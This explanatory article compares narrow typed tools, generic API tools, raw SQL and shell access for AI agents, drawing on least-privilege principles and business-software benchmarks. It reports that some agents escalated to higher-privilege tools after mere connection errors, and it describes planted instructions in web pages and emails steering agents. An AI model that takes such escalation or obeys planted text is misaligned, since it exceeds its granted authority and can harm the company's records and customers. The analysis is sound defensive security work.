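# Structured narrow tools versus unrestricted shell access for AI agents

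## What a shell, a database connection and a narrow tool each let an agent do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after it receives the result of the last one. Companies use agents to write software, answer support requests and update business records. The model produces only text, so it can act on a file, a database or a website only through tools, which are ordinary software that a developer connects to the model.

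A tool that gives *shell access* runs any command line (typed instructions for operating a computer) with the agent's permissions. A tool that gives *raw SQL access* sends a database any statement the agent writes in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. A *narrow tool* performs one defined operation, such as archiving a customer's account, and accepts only listed, checked arguments. Papers also call it a typed tool. An agent's full set of narrow tools is its *tool catalogue*.

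How much access an agent has matters because agents make mistakes, and because they read web pages and emails in which an attacker can plant instructions. An agent with a shell can respond to a bad instruction with almost any action its machine allows. Giving it six narrow tools instead limits it to six kinds of action, which reduces the harm it can do, but users will eventually want something those tools don't provide.

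### The agent loop and the tool call

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides an agent of this kind into the language model and a "harness", the code around it that writes the prompts, processes the answers and calls the tools. The model never executes anything. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies what operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model decides when to request one.

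A tool consists of a name, a schema and code. The schema lists the arguments, their types and sometimes their permitted values. For example, the `get_weather` tool in OpenAI's *Function calling* takes a `location` as text and a `units` value that must be `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. The model receives the name, the schema and a description of the tool's purpose, but not the code. To use the tool, the model makes a *tool call*, which contains the tool's name and a value for each argument.

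In one turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the user's request and the tool definitions, and the model responds with a tool call. The harness runs the named tool's code with the given arguments and sends the output back along with the conversation so far. The model then requests another call or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

Any check on a particular action therefore has to happen after the model writes the call and before the code does something irreversible. The schema is the earliest such check, but it is weak by itself. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls match the schema reliably. Without it, the match is only "best effort", and the developer's code has to check again. Even a call that matches the schema can be wrong, because a schema can require a customer number to be a whole number but can't check whether it belongs to the customer the user meant.

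### One request, made three ways

Suppose a support manager asks an agent to archive the account of customer 4182, and the company keeps its accounts in a database table named `customers`. Through a shell, the agent might write:

`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "UPDATE customers SET status = 'archived' WHERE id = 4182"`

Here `psql` is a program that sends a statement to a database, and `$DATABASE_URL` stands for an address and password already stored on the machine. Through raw SQL access, the agent writes only the statement:

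`UPDATE customers SET status = 'archived' WHERE id = 4182`

And with a narrow tool it writes:

`archive_customer(id=4182)`

When all goes well, all three do the same thing. The code behind `archive_customer` may well contain the same statement shown above it. But a developer wrote the narrow tool's statement once, in advance, and could test it, whereas with the shell or the database connection the agent writes the statement each time.

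Of the three, a shell checks an agent's actions the least. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for the company's standard shell tool, lists two arguments, one that restarts the session and `command`, which is free text, so the schema doesn't rule out any command. The shell checks only that it can parse the line, that the program exists and that the operating system allows this user to run it. Developers must add any further checks, which is hard. Anthropic's sample code permits only nine programs, including `ls`, `cat` and `find`, and rejects operators that chain commands. But it detects operators only when they are separate words, so, as Anthropic points out, `cat data.txt|grep x` gets through. `find . -delete`, which deletes everything under the current folder, also gets through because `find` is on the list. Anthropic calls the check a tripwire for obvious mistakes and relies on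 isolating the whole session for real control.

Another approach is to classify commands. According to Docker's *Shell Tool*, the company's agent software labels every command safe, destructive or unknown before deciding whether to run it. If no pattern matches the `psql` line above, the software labels it unknown, then asks the user in "balanced" mode, refuses to run it in "restricted" mode, or runs it in "autonomous" mode. The software doesn't determine in any of these modes whether the line archives one customer or all of them.

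A database checks somewhat more than a shell does. It confirms that the statement is valid SQL, that the table and columns exist, that the values have the right type, and that the login may run this kind of statement on this table. It also enforces any constraints its designers set. But within those limits, the agent can still do anything the login allows. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool named `execute_sql` that accepts any valid statement, or several separated by semicolons, including statements that change the database's structure or who may use it. If the agent left `WHERE id = 4182` out of the example, the statement would still be valid and would archive every customer.

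With `archive_customer`, the agent cannot make that mistake because it does not write the `WHERE` clause. The function can also check things that a database login does not cover, such as whether the account has an unpaid invoice or whether this manager is responsible for it. The agent can still supply the wrong customer number, but a developer can sometimes prevent that too. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the manager had the customer's page open when making the request, the code could supply the number and the tool would need no arguments.

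A tool limits what an agent can do only if someone writes the checks. If `archive_customer` accepts text and pastes it into a SQL statement, the argument `4182 OR true` archives every customer. *postgres-sql*, a documentation page for a toolkit that turns SQL statements into tools, describes how a developer writes one fixed statement and lists its parameters. But the toolkit also has "template" parameters, which change the text of the statement before it runs. With the page's example, `SELECT * FROM {{.tableName}}`, an agent can read any table that the login can read. That tool looks much like `archive_customer` in a list of tools, even though it allows the agent to do much more.

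### The range from narrow to general

Between the single-purpose function and the shell lie several intermediate designs. The table puts them in rough order.

| Interface | What the agent writes | What the developer fixes beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Values for listed arguments | Each operation and its checks |
| Programmatic tool calling | A program that calls the narrow tools | Each operation, but not the order or number of calls |
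| Generic tool | A request of a set form, on almost any subject | The platform and the form of the request |
| Raw SQL | Any statement | The database and the login |
| Shell | Any command or program | The machine and the account |

In *programmatic tool calling*, the agent writes a program whose only outside actions are calls to the tool catalogue. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of agent interfaces, describes it as a way to chain, loop over and parallelise catalogue functions without giving the agent a shell. An agent could archive fifty accounts with one short program and read back only the failures. In OpenAI's version, documented in *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the program runs in an isolated runtime with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs. The agent gains no new operations, but it can repeat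 the existing ones very quickly. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval.

A program that may act only through a catalogue of tools is as restricted as those tools are. OpenAI allows the catalogue to include a shell, which gives the program shell access. The running example in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* is a `query_database` tool that takes a SQL query as free text.

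A *generic tool* takes input in a fixed form but can perform many different operations. A typical one can send any request to a platform's API, the interface through which other programs use the platform. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of seven tools for ERPNext, a business-management system, that create, read, update and delete records of every document type. For ServiceNow, another business platform, the paper uses 83 tools, most of them tied to specific operations, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how much an agent can do with them.

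Raw SQL access comes in degrees too. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* also lists `execute_sql_readonly`, which accepts any statement that only reads. An agent with this tool could not archive customer 4182 or damage the table, but it could still read every row its login can see.

Google delivers both tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model. This often causes confusion, because MCP doesn't limit how much one tool may do. It specifies how a server lists its tools and how a model's application calls them. Each tool must have a name and an input schema, and servers must validate inputs and control access. `archive_customer` can be offered over MCP, and so can a tool that runs any SQL statement. Bechard and colleagues note of their own comparison that MCP doesn't dictate how many tools a server exposes or how granular they are. A test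 of "MCP against the shell" therefore compares the shell with the particular set of tools the experimenters chose. Servers can attach hints to a tool, and Google marks `execute_sql` as destructive, but hints don't block any action, and under the standard applications must not trust hints from untrusted servers.

### Tool, credential and environment

A developer who wants to prevent an agent from ever deleting a customer can set that limit in the tool or in two other places.

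What an agent can do also depends on its credential and on the environment in which its commands run. A *credential* is the key, token or account whose permissions determine what the agent can do on a remote system. For example, a database administrator can create a login that can only update the `status` column of one table. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a running command can reach. If the sandbox has no route to the customer database, no command the agent runs there can delete a customer's record.

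In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) use "effective authority" to mean every operation on every resource that an agent can bring about, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With an older, broad type of access token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read tools and access to that repository. A newer type of token can grant exactly that access, and GitHub then refuses everything else, however many tools the assistant has. But if the next task is to fix a failed build, the assistant must write code, which the narrow token does not allow.

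It is not obvious whether a narrow tool with a powerful credential is safer than a shell with a weak one. One agent might have only `archive_customer`, a function that logs in to the database as administrator. Another might have a full shell in an empty container, with one read-only login. If the agent with the shell types `DELETE FROM customers`, the database will refuse. That agent can wreck the container, which does little harm, but it can also read every customer's details and, if the network is open, send them elsewhere. The agent with the narrow tool can do none of this as long as the function is sound. But if the function pastes text into SQL, as in the flawed version above, crafted input could run with the administrator's full privileges. Safety with the narrow tool therefore depends on the company's own code, while safety with the shell depends on the database's permissions and the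 container's isolation.

A narrow tool, however, can keep its credential on a server that the agent cannot inspect, whereas a shell can use any credential it can read. Power that a program inherits from its surroundings is called *ambient authority*, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists keys and tokens in environment variables, mounted secrets, and access to internal services among what an agent in the cloud may inherit. The earlier `psql` command worked because an environment variable held the password. If the machine had also held a key to the company's backups, the agent would have had access to those too. For the same reason, adding narrow tools alongside a shell does not limit the agent, because it can still use the shell instead.

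### Blast radius and task success

Two quantities determine whether narrowing is worthwhile. The first is *blast radius*, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to authorise something new. The paper counts credentials, file permissions, network routes and tool endpoints among the things that determine it. An agent with an administrator's shell has an enormous blast radius even if the model is cautious, and forbidding deletion in the prompt does not reduce it.

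An *out-of-scope action* is a change the agent makes that the task neither asked for nor needed. If the agent is asked to archive customer 4182 and also deletes the customer's old invoices to tidy up, the deletion is out of scope. Blast radius concerns what could happen, so its size doesn't determine how often an agent actually takes out-of-scope actions.

The second quantity is *task success*, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. Narrow tools can lower it mainly through the *coverage gap*, the share of tasks that no tool in the catalogue can perform. Suppose the manager now wants to archive every customer who has not logged in for two years, except those with a running contract. One SQL statement can do this, but an agent that has only `archive_customer` cannot find out which customers qualify. Each tool the developer adds, such as a customer search, closes part of the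 gap but also gives the agent a little more reach.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) states that tighter containment limits both the damage an agent can cause and the work it can do, so the designer should look for the tightest containment in which the agent can still finish its task. This is close to least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Some restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more than others. An agent that archives accounts never needs to drop whole tables, so removing that power doesn't affect its work, but if it can't search, half the manager's requests may fail.

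## How limiting each operation limits the damage: the security argument

Narrow tools follow the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed it among eight design principles for computers that many people share, and applied it to users as well as programs. They wrote that the principle primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Agents can make mistakes and can also be attacked, and the principle covers both cases.

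"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline booking system. A reservation agent is allowed to make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent is also allowed to print the passenger list for his own flights. Both employees work with the same data but can perform different operations on it. If the police ask the reservation agent for a passenger list, he can't print one, so the request has to go to someone with the authority to decide.

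Saltzer and Schroeder also described a forerunner of the narrow tool, the *protected subsystem*, a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data. Everyone else can only call the programs at fixed entry points, as an agent does when it calls `archive_customer`. This lets the owner enforce rules that ordinary file permissions can't express, such as releasing the average of a set of values but none of the values themselves.

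Current guidance for agents follows the same principle. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, uses "excessive agency" to mean the weakness that lets a malfunctioning model take damaging actions. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) recommends avoiding open-ended tools where possible. In its example, an application needs to write output to a file. If the developer provides a shell for this, the agent can run any other command too, so a tool that only writes files is safer. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives Android developers the same advice. Excessive agency ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

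### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for narrow tools runs as follows.

1. An agent can do no more damage than there is in the worst state it can bring about.
2. With a shell, an agent can bring about every state that its credential and environment permit.
3. With only narrow tools, an agent can bring about only the states that the code of those tools can produce.
4. So if that code can't produce the worst states that the shell could, narrow tools reduce the most damage the agent can do.

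A "state" here means the condition of everything the agent's actions can affect, including database rows, files, money and what outsiders know. Outsiders' knowledge is included because a leak does harm without changing any record.

Let *R* be the set of states the agent can reach and *d(s)* the damage in state *s*. The blast radius *B* is the largest *d(s)* for any *s* in *R*. If a share *p* of tasks goes wrong and the rest do no harm, the average damage per task is at most *p* × *B*. Narrow tools lower *B*, while a more careful model lowers *p*, as may a prompt that forbids deletion.

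The argument is attractive mainly because none of its premises is about the model. Nobody knows *p* very well, particularly when an attacker is trying to raise it, but a developer can work out *B* by reading the tools' code. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) finds the same idea behind many recent designs, which enforce boundaries through the system's structure rather than through instructions in a prompt.

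The first premise is true by definition. The second is slightly overstated, because an agent can run only the commands it thinks of, and a weak model may never find the ones that lead to the worst state. But a developer who relies on that weakness has to revisit the decision with every new model.

The third premise needs the most care because it requires the tools' code to be sound and *R* to include the results of every possible sequence of calls. One call to `archive_customer` changes one row, but the agent can make that call 10,000 times, and *R* has to include the result. The condition in the conclusion also matters, because a flawed tool with an administrator's login may not meet it.

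### Ways to narrow an operation

The simplest restriction is one record per call. An agent writing SQL can archive every customer by leaving out the `WHERE` clause, but a tool that takes a single customer number limits each mistaken call to one customer. Archiving a table of 10,000 customers would take 10,000 calls, so a person or a call counter could stop the agent partway.

A tool can also *check its arguments* against rules about what they may contain. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, writes such rules in a language called Cedar. Its *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds of $500 or less. AWS runs the check at a gateway outside the agent's code, so the agent can't skip it. The published rule mistakenly tests whether the amount is under 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A customer would complain and somebody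 would fix it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended rules like this one, which grant permission, because a mistake in them tends to block something legitimate, and people notice that quickly. A mistake in a rule that forbids things tends to let something through, and nobody may notice for a long time.

A *precondition* blocks a tool from running until something else has happened. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* for their employer, Skilder, which makes access-control software for agents. Under their simulated company's policy for service outages, an agent had to open a ticket and offer an extension, then a service credit, and could pay a refund only after the customer had declined both. When agents had all the tools and no enforced order, they paid the refund too early in 9 of 30 runs. With a precondition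 on the refund tool, they did so in none. The check blocked an early refund in eight runs, and in six of those the agent went on to pay a valid one. Complete successes rose from 20 runs to 27. Adding the same check to Skilder's own interface also removed the early refunds, but complete successes fell from 25 to 24, so the precondition did not reliably improve the rest of the work. The samples are small, and the vendor built the simulation.

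A precondition is only as reliable as the source of the fact it checks. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes hiding a dangerous tool from the agent until a trusted step has established that its use is authorised. For example, an agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't see `send_email`. The tool appears when the task needs it and the system has recorded that the recipient is confirmed. Only trusted steps, such as asking the user or checking verified metadata, may record this. If the text of an incoming email could set the same value, an attacker could write the confirmation into the email, and the paper reports that the defence then collapses.

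*Reversible deletion* makes the worst state less severe. The agent's tool marks a customer as archived, and a separate program, with a credential the agent doesn't have, deletes archived customers after, say, thirty days. Iyer and Suresh Babu use the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions in a score that determines which route to a goal the agent gets. A read-only step adds a risk penalty of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4, so two reversible steps add a smaller penalty than one irreversible step. They note that the exact value of 4 doesn't matter much as long as the gap is large. Reversible deletion only helps if somebody notices the mistake within the thirty days, and disclosing a customer list to an outsider can't be undone.

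A *dry run* reports what a call would do without doing it, for example "this would archive 9,999 customers". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools support dry runs, previews, confirmation and rollback. If only the agent reads the result, a dry run makes errors less likely but doesn't prevent them, because the agent can misread the number and proceed. It becomes an enforced limit if the tool won't carry out the operation without a code that a person releases after seeing the preview.

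Finally, a tool can have *caps*, either on one call or on everything the agent does in a session or a day. A cap on the total needs a counter that the agent can't reset and that stays accurate when several requests arrive at once. If $500 remains in the day's budget and an agent sends two $300 requests together, software that checks both before subtracting either will approve both, and the agent will spend $600. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by checking the limits and reserving the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. But when an agent has several policies, the protocol approves a payment if any matching policy permits it. A company that adds a generous emergency policy beside a strict everyday one therefore loosens the limit, unless it restricts when the emergency policy applies.

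### A worked example with invented numbers

The value of restricting each operation depends on how often agents fail, how badly they fail, and how much work the restrictions prevent. The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the method.

Suppose a company's database holds 10,000 customers, 1% of an agent's tasks go wrong, and every error does the most damage the agent's access allows. If the agent has raw SQL access and a login that can delete records, an error can empty the table, so the agent loses an average of 1% × 10,000 = 100 records per task. If it instead has only a tool that reversibly archives one customer per call, with a cap of 20 calls per task, an error can wrongly archive at most 20 customers, and the average is 1% × 20 = 0.2 per task.

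The tool also prevents the agent from completing some tasks. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the agent completes 750 with SQL and 400 with the tool. With SQL, it empties ten tables, and the company has to rebuild 100,000 records. With the tool, it wrongly archives 200 customers. The tool therefore spares 99,800 records but leaves 350 more tasks undone, which is about 285 records spared per task. It is worth having if a completed task is worth less than about 285 lost records. If rebuilding a record costs $2, that is $570 per task, and few support requests are worth that much.

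This calculation counts a wrongly archived customer as a lost one, which is unfair to the tool but hardly affects the result. The general formula for the break-even value is

*p* × (*N* − *c*) ÷ *g*

where *p* is the error rate, *N* the number of records that SQL can reach, *c* the cap, and *g* the difference between the shares of tasks completed. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Records lost per task with SQL | Records affected per task with the tool | Break-even value of a completed task, in lost records |
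|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.2 | 285 |
| One task in 10,000 goes wrong | 1 | 0.002 | 2.9 |
| Only one error in 100 is the worst case; the others hit one record | 1.01 | 0.012 | 2.9 |
| With a backup, an emptied table costs as much as 100 lost records | 1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| More tools, with the same cap, raise completed tasks from 400 to 700 | 100 | 0.2 | 1,996 |

The figure of 285 depends heavily on the assumption that every error is a catastrophe, and most errors aren't. If only one in a hundred is, the threshold falls to about $5.70 per task, and SQL becomes the better choice for many tasks. A good backup has a similar effect. Supporters of narrow tools can probably help most by writing more of them, because closing most of the gap in completed work raises the threshold sevenfold.

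In the second and third rows, the agent empties the table about once in 10,000 tasks, which means a 9.5% chance of at least one emptied table over 1,000 tasks. A company without backups might refuse that risk even if the average loss is small, because it would bear the full loss from an emptied table.

If a person can do the 350 tasks that the tool can't, the company loses only the cost of that person's time, not the full value of the work. That favours the tool when the tasks are quick to do by hand, but SQL when each one means searching through thousands of records.

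The example also shows that the cap and the reversibility partly duplicate each other. If the tool deleted records permanently and had no cap, an agent could call it 10,000 times and do as much damage as with SQL, so the company would have given up 350 tasks for no security benefit. Adding the cap alone brings the threshold to 285. Adding reversibility alone brings it to 283, if having to restore an archived record is a hundredth as bad as losing one. By this calculation, a company with either protection gains little from adding the other. It might still want both, because the cap also blocks legitimate bulk work, and records get restored only if somebody notices the mistake.

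All of this takes the completion rates as given, and experimenters have measured real ones on business-software tasks.

### Limits on single calls and limits on totals

A limit on each call does not limit the total. Under the AWS rule, John's agent can't refund $10,000 at once, but the rule doesn't stop it from making twenty-one refunds of $499, which come to $10,479. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only context a policy can use is the input of the current call, so the rule can't take earlier refunds into account. A developer who wants a daily limit has to track the total elsewhere, for example in the refund function.

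A counter can limit repeated refunds, but it doesn't prevent every harmful combination of calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes *local* violations, which are evident from a single call and its arguments, from *cumulative* ones, which are evident only in light of earlier events. A transfer to a forbidden recipient is a local violation. As an example of a cumulative one, an agent might be allowed to read the salary list, write summaries and email an outside consultant. If it emails the consultant a summary of the salaries, it leaks the company's payroll even though each call was permitted.

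To catch this, the system has to track where information came from. In the paper's scheme, a trusted log records each operation with its arguments and effects, and anything the agent makes from several inputs inherits the origins of all of them. The summary would then be marked with the salary list's origin, so the email tool could block sending it outside the company. This takes much more work than checking an argument, because the developer has to track data across every tool in the catalogue.

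*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* also addresses actions that are safe individually but dangerous together, using nested layers of containment. The outer layers are rate limits and budget caps, and the inner layers restrict processes, files and networks. Rate limits mainly provide time to respond, and OWASP lists them among the measures that reduce damage without preventing the problem.

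Even a cap on each session may not limit the total damage. The worked example assumed that errors are independent, so if one failed task archives 20 customers, the next task probably goes well. But a company may run many sessions with the same model and prompt. If an attacker plants an instruction in a help page that the agent reads in every session, 500 sessions with a cap of 20 can archive all 10,000 customers. To limit this damage, the company needs a cap across all its sessions, but any such cap will eventually block a manager who has a good reason to archive many accounts.

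### One general tool in the catalogue

The security argument applies to all of an agent's tools together, so one broad tool can undo the limits set by many narrow ones. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers at the technology company Zup blocked their coding agent's file-deletion tool, then discovered that the agent could still delete files through its unrestricted shell. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. The block didn't meet this requirement because it left deletion through the shell unchecked.

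*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with both narrow and broad tools would use the broad ones only when it had to. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two language models and human reviewers had checked that any one of the tools could complete the task, so an agent never needed the higher privileges. The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, with errors such as lost connections, to see what the agent would do next.

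Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of the scenarios while a sufficient lower-privilege one remained untried. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but GPT-5.2 escalated more often as tools failed. It started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after one lower-privilege tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. These agents were escalating for a bad reason, because a connection error is not evidence that a task needs more authority.

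All of these models have newer successors, and the rates may have come down. That makes little difference to the security argument, because a lower rate reduces only *p*. An agent that picks the broad tool in 1% of tasks has the same blast radius as one that picks it in 60%. Filtering a shell's commands by their text doesn't provide a comparable bound either, because the filter checks how a command is written, while the damage depends on what the command does.

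### A valid call can be the wrong decision

Narrow tools limit what an agent can do, but the agent can still choose wrongly among the actions they allow. In another of Stettler and colleagues' tests, a user demanded an immediate refund of $1,200 from an agent whose limit was $500 per call. The agent should have passed the request to somebody with more authority and paid nothing. When the refund tool had no limit, agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 runs. With Skilder's limit in place, no refund above $500 went through in 60 runs. This is limited evidence, because the limit had to block a larger refund in only one of those runs. In nine runs, the agent wrongly paid $500, an amount that nobody had asked for but the tool allowed.

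The limit reduced the most the company could lose in a call from $1,200 to $500, as expected from the security argument. But it couldn't ensure that $500 was the right amount. Iyer and Suresh Babu plainly acknowledge similar gaps in their own method, which doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool, misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation, or mistakes among the low-risk tools that remain visible.

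Narrowing a tool further can sometimes help. Stettler and colleagues suggest that a refund tool could require a record that the customer accepted a partial refund or that a manager approved it, which would have blocked the nine payments. But a developer can add such a rule only for a mistake that somebody has foreseen, and the rule works only if the software can check the relevant fact. If a manager asks the agent to archive customer 4182 but means 4128, and both customers exist and are eligible, no check on the arguments will catch the mistake.

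## Experiments on business-software tasks: what narrow tools cost in completed work

In the worked example, narrow tools left 350 more tasks undone out of every 1,000. Research teams at ServiceNow and Microsoft measured the loss in experiments on office work such as filing support tickets, raising invoices and editing spreadsheets. Narrow tools lowered the share of tasks completed by 35 to 40 percentage points in ServiceNow's experiment and by 5 to 25 points in Microsoft's. The loss depends mostly on which tools the catalogue contains and how much each can do.

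### Ready-made catalogues against a shell

Bechard and colleagues, the ServiceNow team, published their comparison in March 2026 and have revised it since. It covers 729 tasks on three platforms. Companies use ServiceNow (330 tasks) to run IT support, GitLab (192) to store program code and the discussions around it, and ERPNext (207) to keep business records such as invoices, stock and staff files. A task might be to order an iPad from the company's catalogue, or to create a customer and then a sales invoice for them. The researchers reset the platform before every task. Afterwards, a program checked whether the requested record existed with the right values or, for questions, whether the agent's final message contained the right answer.

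Three agents attempted each task. The first had only the tools from a widely used open-source MCP server for the platform. The second had a shell and used it to send requests to the platform's API. The third operated a web browser, as an employee would. Each ran on the same four models, which were among the best available in early 2026, though newer models have since surpassed them. The table gives the share of tasks completed and, in brackets, the average model cost per attempt.

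| Model | Narrow tools | Shell | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 72.2% ($3.29) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 78.7% ($1.22) | 79.9% ($3.97) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.5% ($0.19) | 73.4% ($0.43) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 77.5% ($0.09) | 68.9% ($0.69) |

Every model completed roughly twice as many tasks with the shell as with narrow tools. Narrow tools cost less per attempt with the two Claude models and slightly more with the other two. Including failed attempts, Sonnet's cost per completed task was $1.55 with narrow tools and $0.77 with the shell. Opus was the only model whose completed tasks cost slightly less with narrow tools, at $1.48 versus $1.55. Three of the models completed about as many tasks with a browser as with the shell, but at roughly two to six times the cost.

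These averages hide large differences between the platforms.

| Platform | Tools in the catalogue | Completed with narrow tools | Completed with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5–18.5% | 73.6–79.1% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2–48.9% | 71.3–80.2% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6–68.9% | 67.6–76.8% |

The loss in completed work was smallest on ERPNext, the platform with the fewest tools. Its seven generic tools can read, create and update any type of record but, unlike the platform's API, can't delete one. ServiceNow's 83 tools are narrower and often didn't match the benchmark's tasks. No task required the fifteen tools that manage software projects or the twelve that edit workflows, while 90 tasks involved ordering from the company's catalogue, which none of the tools can do.

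When the narrow-tool agent had to order an iPad Pro, for example, it found the item but had no way to order it, so it created a support ticket instead. The shell agent got the quotation marks in its request wrong and tried several addresses that didn't exist, then wrote the order to a temporary file and sent it successfully. The scoring program counted the ticket as a failure. This might not have mattered much in a real office, since somebody would have read the ticket and ordered the iPad. A person can often finish the job when a tool is missing, so this sort of failure is less serious than a wrong order.

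### Tasks with no tool, and tools with too few fields

The narrow-tool agents could fail because the catalogue had no tool for the task, or because it had one that wasn't good enough. To separate these causes, Bechard and colleagues removed every type of task that the catalogue had no tool for and compared the agents on the rest.

On ServiceNow this removed 210 of the 330 tasks, including the 90 orders, 40 tasks that asked for figures from dashboard charts and 60 that involved hardware or "problem" records. On GitLab it removed 65 of 192, such as following a user or adding somebody to a project. Some of these concerned milestones. The GitLab server has tools for milestones, but they are off unless an administrator turns them on. On ERPNext it removed only the ten tasks that asked for a deletion. The coverage gap was 64% on ServiceNow, 34% on GitLab and 5% on ERPNext.

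ERPNext's tools rule out deletion, as the security argument recommends, and this gap prevented agents from completing about one task in twenty. ServiceNow's catalogue blocked far more work and gave less protection. It had no tool for ordering a laptop but had one for creating scripts on the ServiceNow server, which agents used on a dozen tasks to work around the missing tools.

On the 444 tasks for which a narrow tool existed, narrow-tool agents completed between 51.6% and 60.0%, and shell agents between 72.7% and 78.8%. The gap was 15–22 points, down from 35–40 on the full benchmark. Because the two sets of tasks differ in size, task counts are more informative than percentages. On the full benchmark, Sonnet completed about 290 more tasks with the shell than with narrow tools, and about 94 of that difference came from tasks for which a tool existed. The proportions were similar for the other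 three models, so missing tools account for around 70% of the difference in completed tasks.

Much of the remaining 30% came from tools that accept too few arguments. A tool such as `create_incident` may offer a handful of fields when the API behind it accepts dozens, so the agent can't set the others even when a task requires it. On ServiceNow, 50 tasks each asked for a new record with specified values. Although the catalogue contained a suitable creation tool for 30 of them, narrow-tool agents completed only 2% of the 50, averaged over the four models, while shell agents completed 89%. On ERPNext, where a single tool creates records of any type, the two kinds of agent did about equally well at creating records, with 65% and 64%.

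The agents' instructions may also explain some of the difference. Of the 120 ServiceNow tasks kept, 80 required a filtered or sorted list, and the scoring program checked the agent's final message for the answer or a web address. On GitLab, the narrow-tool agent's prompt included instructions, with examples, to give a link showing the filtered list. Its ServiceNow prompt requested only a link to the relevant record. The shell agent's ServiceNow prompt didn't request a link to the filtered list either, but it included the platform's filter syntax, which an agent needs to write one. A better prompt might therefore have removed part of the narrow tools' apparent weakness.

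### One generic tool and no shell

Unlike an agent with narrow tools, a shell agent can send any request to the platform's API and use files, programs and scripts on its own machine. Bechard and colleagues tested the first ability without the second by giving an agent a single generic tool, `api_call`, which takes a method (such as GET to read or POST to create), a path, a query and a body. The tool adds the login details and sends the request to one fixed platform. The agent had no shell, files or documentation, so it had to rely on what the model already knew about each API.

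They ran this agent on all 729 tasks with the two Claude models.

| Model | Narrow tools | Generic API tool | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 73.5% ($0.15) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.2% ($0.25) | 78.7% ($1.22) |

The agent with one generic tool did as well as the one with a shell, at a quarter of the cost or less. It scored less than a point higher, which is within the standard error of about 1.5 points. Since the generic tool recovered nearly all the work lost with narrow tools, that loss came almost entirely from gaps in the catalogue and the rigidity of its tools, rather than from the lack of a shell.

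This makes sense given how the agents used the shell. In Sonnet's ServiceNow runs, 97.3% of the commands were calls to `curl`, a program that sends web requests, so the agent used the shell almost entirely to do what `api_call` does.

Other kinds of work would benefit more from shell access. The researchers point out that a shell agent can save a large result to a file and search it there, whereas the generic-tool agent has to read the whole response. A shell script can also update fifty records in one loop, while the generic tool needs fifty separate calls, and `api_call` can't upload files. Few of the benchmark's tasks depend on these abilities, since most need only a handful of requests to one system. The experiment is therefore good evidence about small jobs on well-known platforms, but weaker evidence about bulk work.

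An agent with `api_call`, the generic API tool, can send any request that its credential permits, including one that deletes a record, so it can do as much harm to the company's records as an agent with a shell. But it can't read other files on the machine, contact a different website directly, or see its own login details, which the shell agents in this experiment could read. On tasks like these, a developer who replaces the shell with a generic API tool gets those protections without a measurable drop in completed work. Protecting the records themselves requires something more, such as a check inside the tool that refuses deletions, or a weaker credential, which the researchers would make the main control.

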